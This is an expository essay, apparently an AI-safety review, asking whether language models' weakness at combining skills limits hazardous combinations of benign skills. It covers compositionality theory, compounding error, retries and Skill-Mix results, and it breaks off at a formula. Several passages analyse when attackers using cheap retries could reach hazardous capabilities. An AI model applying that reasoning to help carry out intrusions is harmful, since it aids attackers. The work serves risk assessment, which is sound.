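# Whether language models' weakness at combining skills limits the hazards that benign skills can form

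## The question and its terms

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A single model can translate a letter, find a mistake in software, explain a chemistry paper and draft a sales email. Many tasks require several of these abilities together, and language models often fail at such tasks even when they can do each part separately. Researchers call combining abilities in this way "composition".

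Most research on language models' weakness at combining skills is about how intelligent or useful the models are, but the weakness also bears on safety. Breaking into a company's computer network, for instance, may require only ordinary abilities used together, none of which would be alarming alone. If models combine their abilities badly, harms of this kind could be rarer than a list of those abilities would suggest. It is unclear whether this protection would last, since models keep improving and the weakness could be a permanent feature of how they work or a temporary stage.

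### Skills, combinations and depth

A skill is something a model can do when someone asks for that alone, such as reading code or writing a persuasive email. Developers also use the word for an installable bundle of instructions and code that gives an AI agent a new function, but here that is called a skill package. Having a skill is a matter of degree. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define capabilities by the task, how competently a system performs it, and under what conditions. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, measure competence in a skill as the fraction of test questions a model answers correctly when the questions concern pieces of text that call for that skill.

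Composition means using two or more skills together to produce a result that needs all of them. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write the simplest case as g(f(x)). For example, f might map a book to its author, and g an author to a birth year. A model may name John Boyne as the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and give 1971 as his birth year, yet get the year wrong when the question mentions only the book. The compositionality gap is the share of questions that a model gets wrong despite answering every part correctly.

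Depth, written k, is the number of skills or steps that a combination requires. Counting skills is different from counting steps. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) counts skills. For example, a model might have to write two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and a particular form of argument, in any order, so k is 3. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents a task as a network of operations and measures the longest path from the input to the answer.

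A task can need far fewer rounds than capabilities, because many capabilities can run in parallel. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) breaks booking a trip to Paris into twelve capabilities, which take only five rounds. Understanding the request allows the flight search, hotel search and visa check to start. The search results and the traveller's profile then allow a price comparison, which leads to the bookings. Flight, hotel and insurance together make a discounted package possible.

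A benign skill does no serious harm on its own. A hazardous combination is a set of benign skills that together can cause serious harm. For example, security staff find weak points in software, marketers write emails that people act on, and project managers keep long projects in order. Someone who used all three skills against somebody else's network would have much of what an intrusion requires. Bengio and colleagues similarly apply the term "dual-use" to science that can serve medicine or energy but can also be used to make weapons.

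In Spera's formal model, rules have several preconditions and fire only when all of them are present, so two agents that each hold one precondition of a forbidden result can reach it together but not alone. In the basic version, a rule always fires once its preconditions are met, whereas a language model may have every skill in the set and still fail to combine them. The dispute is about how often that happens and how long it will continue.

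### Three places where composition can happen

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the input passes once through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top, and composition may have to happen within that single pass. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model has learned that Alice's son is Bob and, separately, that Bob's wife is Carol. Someone asks for the wife of Alice's son and wants an immediate answer. The lower layers find Bob. Higher layers then have to look up Bob's wife, but training may have stored that fact only in the lower layers, where a direct question about Bob would need it, and the computation has already passed those layers.

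*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes the general problem for transformers, the type of network behind most modern language models. A transformer has a limited number of layers, and each update that depends on the one before has to happen in a higher layer, unless the model can collapse several updates into one.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, lets a model combine facts across several passes instead of within one. The model writes "Alice's son is Bob" before it answers, which makes Bob's name part of the input. The next pass starts from the bottom layer with the name already available, so the model can use it to look up Bob's wife. In a single pass, the model identified Bob at too high a layer to do this. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains this in terms of computing theory. Written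 steps supply serial computation, in which each operation waits for the last, and which a shallow transformer otherwise lacks. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) works out how the amount they supply depends on the number of steps the model may write.

An AI agent combines skills through a series of actions. It consists of a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that passes information to the model and turns its output into actions such as running a program or sending a message. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) stresses that the scaffold changes a great deal, because the model receives a stream of material from many sources instead of one tidy question, and its answers have effects. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent calls a tool,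 observes what happened and adapts to errors. Intermediate results are stored in files, in program output and on web pages. If a script crashes, the agent gets an error message and can try again, which is impossible within a single pass through the network.

So a failure inside one pass is some evidence about written reasoning, though weak, and weaker still about agents. Mozer and colleagues point out that people make many inferences automatically, without stating them. Someone who reads that Fred took out his fishing pole and drove to the bank assumes a river bank without noticing a choice. If a model makes this inference inside a pass and then loses track of it, written reasoning will help only if the model happens to write down which bank is meant. Written reasoning and agents also have their own problems, since a wrong written step becomes input to later steps, and an agent can respond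 to an error message by repeating the faulty call.

### Who does the combining

A program can combine the skills in place of the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a pile of disks between three pegs. With twenty disks, the puzzle takes just over a million moves. The program puts each move to the model as a fresh question, with only the information that the move requires, so the model handles only one move at a time. It repeats the question until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes, discarding responses whose form suggests faulty reasoning, and then carries the winning result into the next question.

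The design works only if someone knows how to divide the task into steps and the right answer at each step is more likely than any wrong one. Dividing the task is easy for a puzzle with a known solution, but it may be most of the work in an intrusion into an unfamiliar network.

A person can also combine the skills. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno describes the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible as a gate. The actor's expertise, money, equipment and access form a ladder towards it, and AI adds rungs to those already in place. An expert who lacks one skill can get it from a model and combine it with the rest unaided, so the model's weakness at composition hardly matters. A novice who needs the model to plan and coordinate the whole task depends completely on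 composition, as does an agent that works without supervision. Sometimes the actor lacks materials rather than skills, and a model that can explain uranium enrichment cannot supply the uranium.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that an assessment should examine each ability and how the abilities interact in the deployed system, since several moderate abilities may be enough to create a hazard in a suitable workflow.

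### The limit view and the delay view

The limit view holds that weak composition keeps most hazardous combinations out of models' reach, and will continue to do so. Its best source is Dziri and colleagues' work on arithmetic and logic puzzles, which was not about hazards. They propose that transformers solve multi-step problems largely by matching them to pieces of worked problems in the training data, rather than by learning a general procedure. Matching fails on new combinations, and an early mistake spoils every later step that depends on it. The limit view adds that the number of possible combinations grows so fast with depth that training text can contain only a small fraction of them. If models succeed mainly on familiar combinations, most of the hazardous ones are beyond them, and more training of the same sort will not change this much.

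The delay view holds that weak composition only postpones these combinations until models improve. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the arithmetic for this view in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, though they are interested in the economic value of longer tasks. If a model's per-step accuracy, its chance of getting one step of a chain right, is p for every step, the steps are independent and the model never repairs a mistake, then it completes a chain of t steps with probability p^t. At 99 percent per step, a chain of a hundred steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time.

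The limit view relies on this same compounding, but one can also use it to solve for length. If a model completes each step with probability p, the longest chain it completes with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For an even chance of success, 99 percent accuracy per step allows about 69 steps and 99.9 percent allows about 693. This improvement of less than one percentage point would barely show up on a short test, but it makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

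Because of these assumptions, the formula underestimates models that repair their mistakes and overestimates models whose accuracy drops as the work gets longer. It also assumes that the model has a fair chance of getting each step right, which includes knowing what the next step is. Sinha and colleagues separate planning (deciding on the steps) from execution (carrying them out), and set out to measure execution. Someone who holds the limit view could therefore accept all the arithmetic and argue that the limit is in planning.

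At any one date, the two views predict much the same thing, that models fail beyond some depth. They differ on what happens as models improve. On the limit view, the ceiling persists. Single skills get better, but the compositionality gap stays or closes only for combinations close to the training data. On the delay view, the threshold moves. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) discusses a definition that suits this prediction, based on the largest k at which a model stays below an acceptable error rate. The test is whether that k grows with model size. Deciding between the views therefore requires comparing models across sizes or generations, since testing one model can hardly settle it.

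Between these two possibilities, the threshold might move for a while and then stall, or move for agents but not for single passes. It also matters which systems the ceiling applies to, because a limit on one design does not necessarily hold for its successor. Dziri and colleagues make their claim about unmodified transformers, and suggest pairing the models with planning modules. Fu and colleagues propose a network that runs the same layers more than once, so that facts stored in early layers become available again.

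### What "limits how often" can mean

Weak composition could limit hazards by leaving a given model unable to combine some sets of skills, whatever their size, perhaps because nothing like those combinations appears in its training. It could instead rule out long combinations and leave every short one available. Or models might manage the same combinations as they would if they were better at combining skills, but less reliably, succeeding in, say, one attempt out of ten.

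How much protection this weakness gives depends on the hazard and the attacker. A limit on how many skills a model can combine guards only against hazards that need many skills, and the hazard in Spera's smallest case has just two parts. Low reliability protects mainly when attempts are expensive or a single failure would expose the attacker. It does little to stop an attacker who can retry cheaply and can tell when an attempt has worked, because at a success rate of one in ten, ten independent attempts give about a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

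Being able to form a combination is also different from forming it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish a capability, roughly that a model would usually succeed if it tried, from a propensity, which is a tendency in its behaviour. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures propensities separately and treats the two as interacting, so a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion. How often hazardous combinations occur in use depends on the model's ability and tendencies, what users ask for, and which tools the agent has. Weak composition directly affects only ability. A count of real incidents reflects all of these factors and omits any incidents that nobody noticed.

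## What theory predicts about combining skills

How much a model's weakness at combining skills limits hazards depends partly on how many hazardous combinations exist. A hundred skills can form 4,950 pairs, about 3.9 million sets of four and about 1.9 trillion sets of nine. Even if only a tiny share of these sets is dangerous, there may be many hazards, but a model that becomes slightly less reliable with each added skill would fail to combine the skills in nearly all of the larger sets.

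### A count with assumed numbers

A simple formula shows how these two effects trade off. The numbers here are assumptions chosen for illustration, not estimates.

Suppose a model has N skills. Each skill in a combination multiplies the model's chance of success by q and the share of combinations that is dangerous by d. There are C(N,k) ways to choose k skills out of N, so a model that tries every combination of depth k once can expect to complete this many hazardous ones:

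C(N,k) × (qd)^k

If N is 100 and d is 0.1, one in 100 pairs of skills is dangerous, as is one in 10,000 sets of four. Single skills do not count, because they are benign by definition.

| Skills combined (k) | Possible sets | Hazards reached at q = 0.5 | Hazards reached at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 12 | 50 |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 25 | 392 |
| 6 | 1.2 billion | 19 | 1,192 |
| 9 | 1.9 trillion | 4 | 1,902 |
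| All depths from 2 up | | about 125 | about 13,770 |

The count peaks at four skills when q = 0.5, compared with nine for a model that combines skills perfectly (q = 1). Weak composition removes about 99 percent of the hazards in this example, and it removes a greater share of the larger sets. A quarter of the dangerous pairs remain, compared with one in 512 of the dangerous sets of nine.

Supporters of the limit view can cite the 99 percent, while supporters of the delay view can cite how quickly the total grows as q rises. The total is about 330 at q = 0.6 and about 2,190 at q = 0.8, and each further increase of 0.1 in q multiplies it by roughly two and a half. The added hazards are also longer combinations on average than the old ones, so experience with short combinations would be a poor guide to them.

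Nobody has measured d, and the result depends heavily on it. A model that combines skills perfectly reaches less than one hazard in total if d is 0.01, and about 83 million if d is 0.2. Tests of single skills do not measure d, since every skill in a hazardous combination passes them. A count of known hazards would not determine d either, because the formula depends only on the product of q and d.

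The formula also treats skills as interchangeable and independent, which they are not. A few skills, such as finding weak points in software, may appear in a large share of all hazards, so a model's ability to combine those few would matter a great deal. A set of nine skills also contains 36 pairs, so if one pair in a hundred is dangerous, about 30 percent of sets of nine include a dangerous pair. The count therefore makes sense only for hazards that need every skill in the set.

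### Compounding error and sudden emergence

In the formula, each added skill multiplies the chance of success by q, just as each step of a chain multiplies it by the per-step accuracy. Over 32 steps, an accuracy of 90 percent per step gives a 3 percent chance of finishing without a mistake. At 95 percent the chance is 19 percent, and at 99 percent it is 72 percent.

This can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose each generation of models makes half as many errors per step as the one before, starting from 20 percent. The success rate on the 32-step task would then be 0.1, 3, 19, 44, 67 and 82 percent over six generations. Someone who tested only the whole task would see almost no success in the first two generations and then a rapid rise. Scoring each step separately would show accuracy climbing from 80 to 90 to 95 percent over the first three generations.

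Researchers use "emergence" for abilities that seem to appear as models grow. Arora and Goyal note that the rise can look quick on a graph with a logarithmic scale, but that performance on most tasks improves gradually. They prefer the term "slow emergence". The multiplicative account fits this gradual improvement, though not in every case. If a model cannot do one step of a chain at all, its success rate on the whole chain stays at zero however good the other steps become, and acquiring that skill would produce a real jump.

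A near-zero score on a long dangerous task is therefore weak evidence of safety. The model could be two generations away from succeeding half the time, or it could be unable to do an essential step and may never succeed. Scores on the separate steps would help distinguish these cases.

### Whether models can repair their errors

Yann LeCun is the best-known proponent of the view that compounding error is a basic flaw of language models. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that every token a model writes has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If these errors are independent, which he calls "a very strong assumption", the chance of staying inside that set falls exponentially as the answer gets longer.

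Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, writes this as (1 − e)^n, where n is the number of tokens in the answer and e is the chance of error per token. This has the same form as p^t. If e is 1 percent, half of all answers contain an error after about 70 tokens, or a few sentences. Models routinely write correct answers much longer than that, so either e is very small or the formula leaves something out.

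Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions, including that a model never recovers from an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds that assumption into a formal version of the argument by measuring distance from the right answer in a way that can only grow as the text gets longer. The main objection in *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is to this assumption. Written reasoning often makes a correct final answer more likely as it goes on, which could not happen if error only grew.

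As an alternative, Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, where each step carries a chance e of going off track and a chance r of getting back on. If e is 1 percent and r is 10 percent, the chance of being on track settles at r/(e + r), or about 91 percent, however long the task is. With no repair, it would be about 0.004 percent after a thousand steps, so even a modest ability to fix mistakes greatly changes the prediction for long tasks.

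Agents repair many of their own errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 records of agents browsing the web and working with documents and spreadsheets. They found 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. In 172 of those cases, the agent showed no visible sign of noticing the error, and the problem went away as it continued the task.

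Other results are less encouraging. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from only about 19 percent of its faulty steps. Better models may not be better at repair. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models that tried to fix their errors without outside feedback. The weakest initially answered 66 percent of questions correctly and fixed 26.8 percent of its errors, while the strongest started at 94 percent and fixed 16.7 percent. Perhaps the few errors that a strong model still makes are the hard ones, in which case r could fall while e improves.

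In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked at 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. This shows that having the evidence is not enough to ensure that agents act on it, but it does not conflict with Duan and colleagues' result, because a sample of failed runs leaves out runs that succeeded because an error was repaired.

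Two further complications favour LeCun's side. The first is that a model's mistakes stay in the text it reads before its next step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) illustrates this by setting the failure rate at step t to the starting rate times (1 + c)^(t−1), where c measures how much earlier errors disturb later steps. With a starting rate of 1 percent and c at 0.05, the rate at step 32 is about 4.5 percent. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit c to data. Such an effect would not change the chance of a flawless run, but it would make recovery from a mistake harder.

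*Beyond pass@1* (2026), an analysis of 23,392 agent runs, reports that one model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 22 percent of long tasks, where independent errors would predict 33 percent. Applying the same rule to the average of all ten models gives about 34 percent, but the actual average was 50.5 percent, so assuming independent errors can evidently underestimate success as well as overestimate it.

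Some errors are also permanent, so repair delays failure on long tasks but does not prevent it. An agent that has sent a message or deleted a file cannot undo this by thinking again. If one error in ten is beyond repair and the model fixes the rest quickly, its chance of success still decays exponentially, but at about a tenth of the rate, reaching 50% after roughly 700 steps instead of 70.

### Retries

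A model that cannot fix a failed attempt may still be able to start again. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 300 independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The number of attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one success is roughly three divided by the success rate.

Checking each step helps far more than checking only the final result. For the 32-step chain at 90 percent accuracy per step, someone who can check only the final result needs about 29 complete runs on average, or more than 900 steps, while someone who can check every step and repeat those that fail needs about 36 steps. Miranda gives the example of Lean, a programming language that can verify mathematical proofs, which lets a model go back and try another step whenever one is invalid.

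This favours attacks on software, where trying something is often enough to check it, since a program runs or crashes and a password works or does not. A dangerous physical project may give no clear signal for weeks, and each attempt may use up materials.

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and each failure a 1 percent chance of exposing the attacker, the attacker has about an even chance of succeeding before being exposed. If the risk of exposure is 10 percent, that chance falls to about 9 percent, however many attempts the attacker planned.

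An agent can do damage by repeating an attempt. Wang and colleagues point out that when current software restores an agent to an earlier state, the agent may repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments.

How much repeated attempts help also depends on whether their errors are independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) distinguishes errors that vary from one sample to the next from systematic ones, such as gaps in knowledge, which are much the same every time. A model with a 1 percent success rate might solve every problem one time in a hundred, or it might always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the rest. Three hundred attempts at a single problem would help a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second.

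The q in the count of hazards is ambiguous in the same way. If q is the chance of success per attempt, a model at q = 0.5 completes a given set of nine skills about once in 512 attempts, and about 1,500 attempts give it a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts would then recover most of the hazards that weak composition had removed. But if q is the share of combinations that a model can do at all, retrying recovers none of them. The view that weak composition limits hazards depends on something close to this second reading.

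### What a single pass cannot compose

Mathematicians have looked for combinations that a transformer cannot do, whatever its training. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, study prompts that first list people's mothers (John's mother is Helen, Charlotte's mother is Eve, and so on) and then list professions (Helen is a doctor, Jane is a teacher). The prompt ends with the question of what John's mother does for a living.

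Their proof turns the prompt into a game with three players. Grace knows the list of mothers, Faye knows the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye does not know whose profession Xavier needs, so she has to send the whole list. If there are n people and n possible professions, that takes n log₂ n bits.

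In a single transformer layer, information from Faye's part of the prompt reaches the answer's position only through a few weighted sums, computed by attention heads (the units that gather information from elsewhere in the text). The capacity of these sums in bits is the number of heads, times one more than the width of each head, times the number of bits used for each number. If this capacity is less than n log₂ n, at least two different lists of professions look identical to Xavier, so he must get some questions wrong. The probability of error is at least a third of the fraction of the n log₂ n bits that exceeds the capacity.

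The theorem applies only to fairly long lists. A layer with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 heads of width 128 and uses 16-bit numbers, so it can pass on about 66,000 bits. For a layer of that size, each list must have more than about 5,300 entries before the theorem applies. The theorem also covers only one layer, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers.

For networks with more layers, Peng and colleagues rely on a conjecture about computer memory, L ≠ NL, that most specialists believe. If it is true, transformers of any fixed depth fail on sufficiently long versions of several basic problems, including deciding whether a series of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. Here too, the result does not cover short chains, because the difficulty arises only when the number of steps exceeds roughly the logarithm of the prompt's length. Peng and colleagues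 describe such results as "mere warnings".

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit on combining functions without relying on a conjecture. The task is to apply several functions in a row, each to the result of the one before, when the prompt lists the last function first. Each position in a language model's input can draw only on earlier text, so the model processes the description of the last function without information about which of its values will be needed. A network of m layers cannot apply m functions unless its size grows with the length of the prompt. Adding one layer makes the task easy even for a small network.

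The theorem does not apply to prompts of any realistic length, so it is weaker support for the limit view than it seems. It holds when heads × width × precision is at most n^(2^(−4m)), where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, solved this for n. For a 28-layer model, the prompt would need about 10^(10^34) tokens.

The number of layers also doesn't always have to grow in proportion to the number of steps. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) studies a task in which each item in a text points back to an earlier one and the network has to follow k of these pointers. About log k layers are enough. One layer can join pairs of pointers into jumps of two, the next can join those into jumps of four, and so on, so five rounds of joining cover 32 steps. But a network may not learn this shortcut. The models in *Language models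 can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) looked up one fact after another in successive layers, which uses up layers much faster.

*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys results of this kind and adds an argument about precision. Neural networks are good at approximating smooth functions, where a small change in the input makes a small change in the output. Many exact tasks are not smooth. For example, adding 1 to 999,998 changes one digit, but adding 1 to 999,999 changes all of them.

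If one application of a function can stretch a small error by a factor L, and the network's error on a single step is ε, then after k steps the survey bounds the total error by

L^k × ε

With L = 2 and an initial error of 0.001, the bound passes 1 after ten steps. Yuan and colleagues conclude that errors grow exponentially unless each step is extraordinarily precise. The inequality doesn't establish this, because it gives only a ceiling on the error, and the actual error may be far below it. It shows that accuracy on one step can't guarantee accuracy over many steps, but not that accuracy must collapse.

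### How written reasoning changes the result

Written reasoning removes the obstacle in Chen and colleagues' theorem. A single-layer network can apply the functions one at a time if it writes down each result, which takes only one written step per function. Writing also limits the growth of small numerical errors, because a model that gives a digit a probability slightly below 1 still writes the whole digit, and the next step starts from an exact value. The model can still write the wrong digit, which is the same compounding error that p^t describes.

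How much a transformer can compute depends on how many reasoning steps it writes. According to results collected by Yuan and colleagues, a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input size helps a little. With T steps, a transformer of fixed depth can imitate any logical circuit of T gates, so a model that can write enough steps can in principle carry out any computation of manageable size. Peng and colleagues prove that, for a long enough cascade of functions, a single layer needs a number of written steps that grows at least with the square root of n/(heads × width × precision). Written reasoning therefore makes composition possible, but it can take many steps, and the model can make an error at each one.

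*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it. The paper proves that no transformer, however it is trained, can exceed this ceiling when its written reasoning is replaced with filler or a repetition of the question. The finished reasoning must also contain enough for the model to read off the answer in one further pass, so all the work that has to happen in sequence happens in the written steps.

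He and colleagues tested small transformers on combining a series of rearrangements of five objects, in order, into one. Earlier work puts the best possible accuracy on this task at chance for a model that can't use written intermediate results. Transformers that wrote down the running result solved every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements, but fell to chance when the researchers erased what they had written. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, where the ceiling is unknown, open models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy when their written reasoning was erased. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did no harm, but shuffling the individual tokens did as much harm as erasing everything.

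Kurtulush found a similar dependence by comparing immediate answers with reasoned ones in three open models. Written reasoning added 54 to 68 points on two mathematics tests and at most 5 points on two tests made up largely of factual questions. Accuracy without reasoning fell as problems required more steps, while accuracy with reasoning stayed about the same. So a single pass has a real bottleneck at ordinary prompt lengths, even though the theorem that inspired the experiment does not prove one there. On a programming test, however, reasoning raised the largest model's score by 23 points but lowered the smallest model's by 29.

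These results restrict where a permanent limit could exist in the dispute between the two views. A model that must answer immediately, or whose written steps have been removed, has a limit on some tasks that no amount of training can remove. That limit does not apply to models that are allowed to write at length, or to agents that store intermediate results in files. For those systems, the possible obstacles that the theorems leave are compounding errors and how well the model chooses its steps.

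### Competence on combinations absent from training

The impossibility proofs concern steps that depend on one another in a fixed order. Many combinations instead require several skills at once. For example, writing a persuasive email about a software fault takes knowledge of software, a sense of the reader and command of the language. Arora and Goyal's theory covers this broader kind of combination. It supports the delay view because it predicts that models become competent at sets of skills soon after they become competent at single ones, even for sets that never occurred in training.

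They begin with prediction loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. For one well-studied family of models, called Chinchilla, the loss is about

1.61 + 406.4/(parameters)^0.34 + 410.7/(training tokens)^0.28

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. The 1.61 is the unpredictability of language itself, since several words can often follow equally well, and no model can get below it. The other two terms are the excess loss, which reflects the model's own failings. Making the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess. The total hardly moves, because most of it is the fixed part, and this is why a tiny improvement in the overall loss can go with a large improvement in ability.

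Arora and Goyal next connect excess loss with understanding. Their example is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that considers both readings equally likely will make worse predictions wherever pronouns are ambiguous. The theory assumes that one could attach multiple-choice questions to every piece of text so that a model's errors on the questions closely track its excess loss.

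The theory uses a network that links each piece of text to the skills it requires. It assumes that each text requires a certain number of skills, drawn at random from a long list. A model that makes mistakes on 5 percent of texts does not necessarily have an error rate of about 5 percent on each skill, because the mistakes might all fall on texts that need the same few skills.

The main theorem shows that they cannot pile up very much. Let θ be the share of texts with mistakes and s the number of skills per text. Then at most a fraction α of skills can have an error rate above βθ, provided that

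H(θ) < s × θ × D(βα‖α)

Here H(θ) measures how many ways there are to choose which texts have mistakes, and D measures how unlikely it is for a fraction βα of random links to land on a fraction α of the skills. When D outweighs H(θ), no choice of faulty texts could concentrate the mistakes any further. For texts that need eight skills each, with mistakes on 5 percent of them, the condition implies that at least 80 percent of skills have an error rate of at most about 17 percent. Texts that need more skills give a tighter guarantee, so the theory predicts that complex writing is better training material than simple writing.

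The argument extends the theorem from single skills to combinations by joining random groups of k texts into long texts. A long text counts as wrong if the model makes a mistake anywhere in it. Long texts have k times the loss of short ones, but they also have k times as many skills, which one can regard as random sets of k. If the model's excess loss falls by a factor of k, the loss on the long texts equals the earlier loss on the short ones, and the theorem applies as before, with sets of k skills in place of single skills.

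Halving the excess loss makes a model at least as competent on pairs of skills as it was on single skills. Excess loss halves with every tenfold increase in size and data, so a model reaches its original single-skill competence on pairs after one such increase, on sets of four after two, and on sets of eight after three. These are lower bounds, so real progress could be quicker.

Arora and Goyal illustrate this with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens should be proficient in most combinations of eight. There are about 10^32 ways to list eight skills, far more than the number of tokens in the training data, so the model must be competent at a vast number of combinations it has never seen. This contradicts the limit view's inference that a combination absent from training is out of the model's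 reach.

Under the theory, doubling the depth of skill combination through size alone takes about a hundred times as much computation each time, because training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If nothing else improved, this requirement could delay deeper combinations for years.

The result depends on several assumptions, and the most important for hazards is that skills mix randomly. Arora and Goyal allow for text that falls into separate clusters, such as news, science and programming, with random mixing inside each one. The guarantee then covers combinations that could occur within a cluster. A hazardous combination might join skills that rarely appear in the same kind of text, and the guarantee would not cover it.

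A later theory, *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, explicitly requires a model to see enough texts in which pairs of skills appear together before it can combine them. This requirement is much easier to meet than seeing every large set of skills, since 10,000 skills form only about 50 million pairs, but it still excludes skills that people never use together in writing.

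The theory also covers only competence at answering questions about a text. Understanding a description of a break-in is easier than carrying out a break-in, and Arora and Goyal leave writing and dialogue for later work. They take the fall in loss as given, so they cannot predict how fast loss falls in a specialised field. Their theory implies that models learn combinations of rare skills later than combinations of common ones.

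Finally, the guarantee covers most sets of skills, not all. The model may do badly on the rest, which make up a fifth of sets in the worked example. With d at 0.1, only one in ten thousand sets of four skills is dangerous, so every dangerous set could be among those the model does badly on. For that to happen, models would have to be worse at hazardous combinations than at others of the same size and rarity, and neither the theorem nor the impossibility proofs give a reason to expect that.

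## Tests of trained models on new combinations

Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that a good enough model can combine sets of skills that never appeared together in its training text. Researchers can test this by asking a trained model for a combination it has probably never seen and scoring the result.

### Skill-Mix

Yu and colleagues built the Skill-Mix test from 101 skills and 100 topics. The skills come from textbooks on logic, rhetoric and reasoning about other minds. Each has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so any large model has been trained on text about it. The topics, such as gardening and duelling, are fairly rare in ordinary text. For each question, a program draws k skills and one topic at random. The model receives a definition and an example of each skill, and must write at most k − 1 sentences on the topic that together show all k skills. It can then revise its answer.

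In one test, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to write three sentences about duelling that contained a metaphor, a self-serving bias, some common-knowledge physics and a statistical syllogism (an argument from what is true of most members of a group). It wrote as a boastful duellist who calls the fight a "dance with steel", compares the certainty of victory to that of an object falling, claims to be nimble because most renowned duellists are, and says that only uneven ground could explain a defeat. GPT-4 used four sentences instead of three, but corrected this when the researchers asked it to check. The researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

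Another model grades each text out of k + 3 points, one for each of the k skills and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and respecting the length limit. The model under test writes three texts for each combination, the grader marks each text three times, and the best text counts. Yu and colleagues spot-checked the grades and asked five language researchers to grade a small sample. The researchers' grades differed from one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades.

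The table shows the share of combinations that earned full marks when GPT-4 graded them. The strict version leaves out 17 common skills and gives no credit for a skill the text mentions by name.

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, strict version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
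| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

All these models date from 2023, so their scores are of historical interest only, but how the scores fall as k rises is still informative. At k = 6, GPT-4 showed 84 percent of the requested skills on average. If it missed skills independently of one another, it would show all six about 35 percent of the time. It actually did so 29 percent of the time. Most of the steep fall in full marks therefore comes from individual misses compounding, and a small part from the extra difficulty each added skill brings.

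Ordinary test scores predicted these results poorly. Tigerbot-70B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular public leaderboard but earned full marks on only 6 percent of pairs, compared with 28 percent for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat.

Yu and colleagues also estimated how often a model could have copied its answer from training text. Suppose a piece of text shows a given skill with probability p_s and concerns a given topic with probability p_t, and the training data contain L sentences. The expected number of passages that show a particular set of k skills on a particular topic is then

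p_s^k × p_t × L

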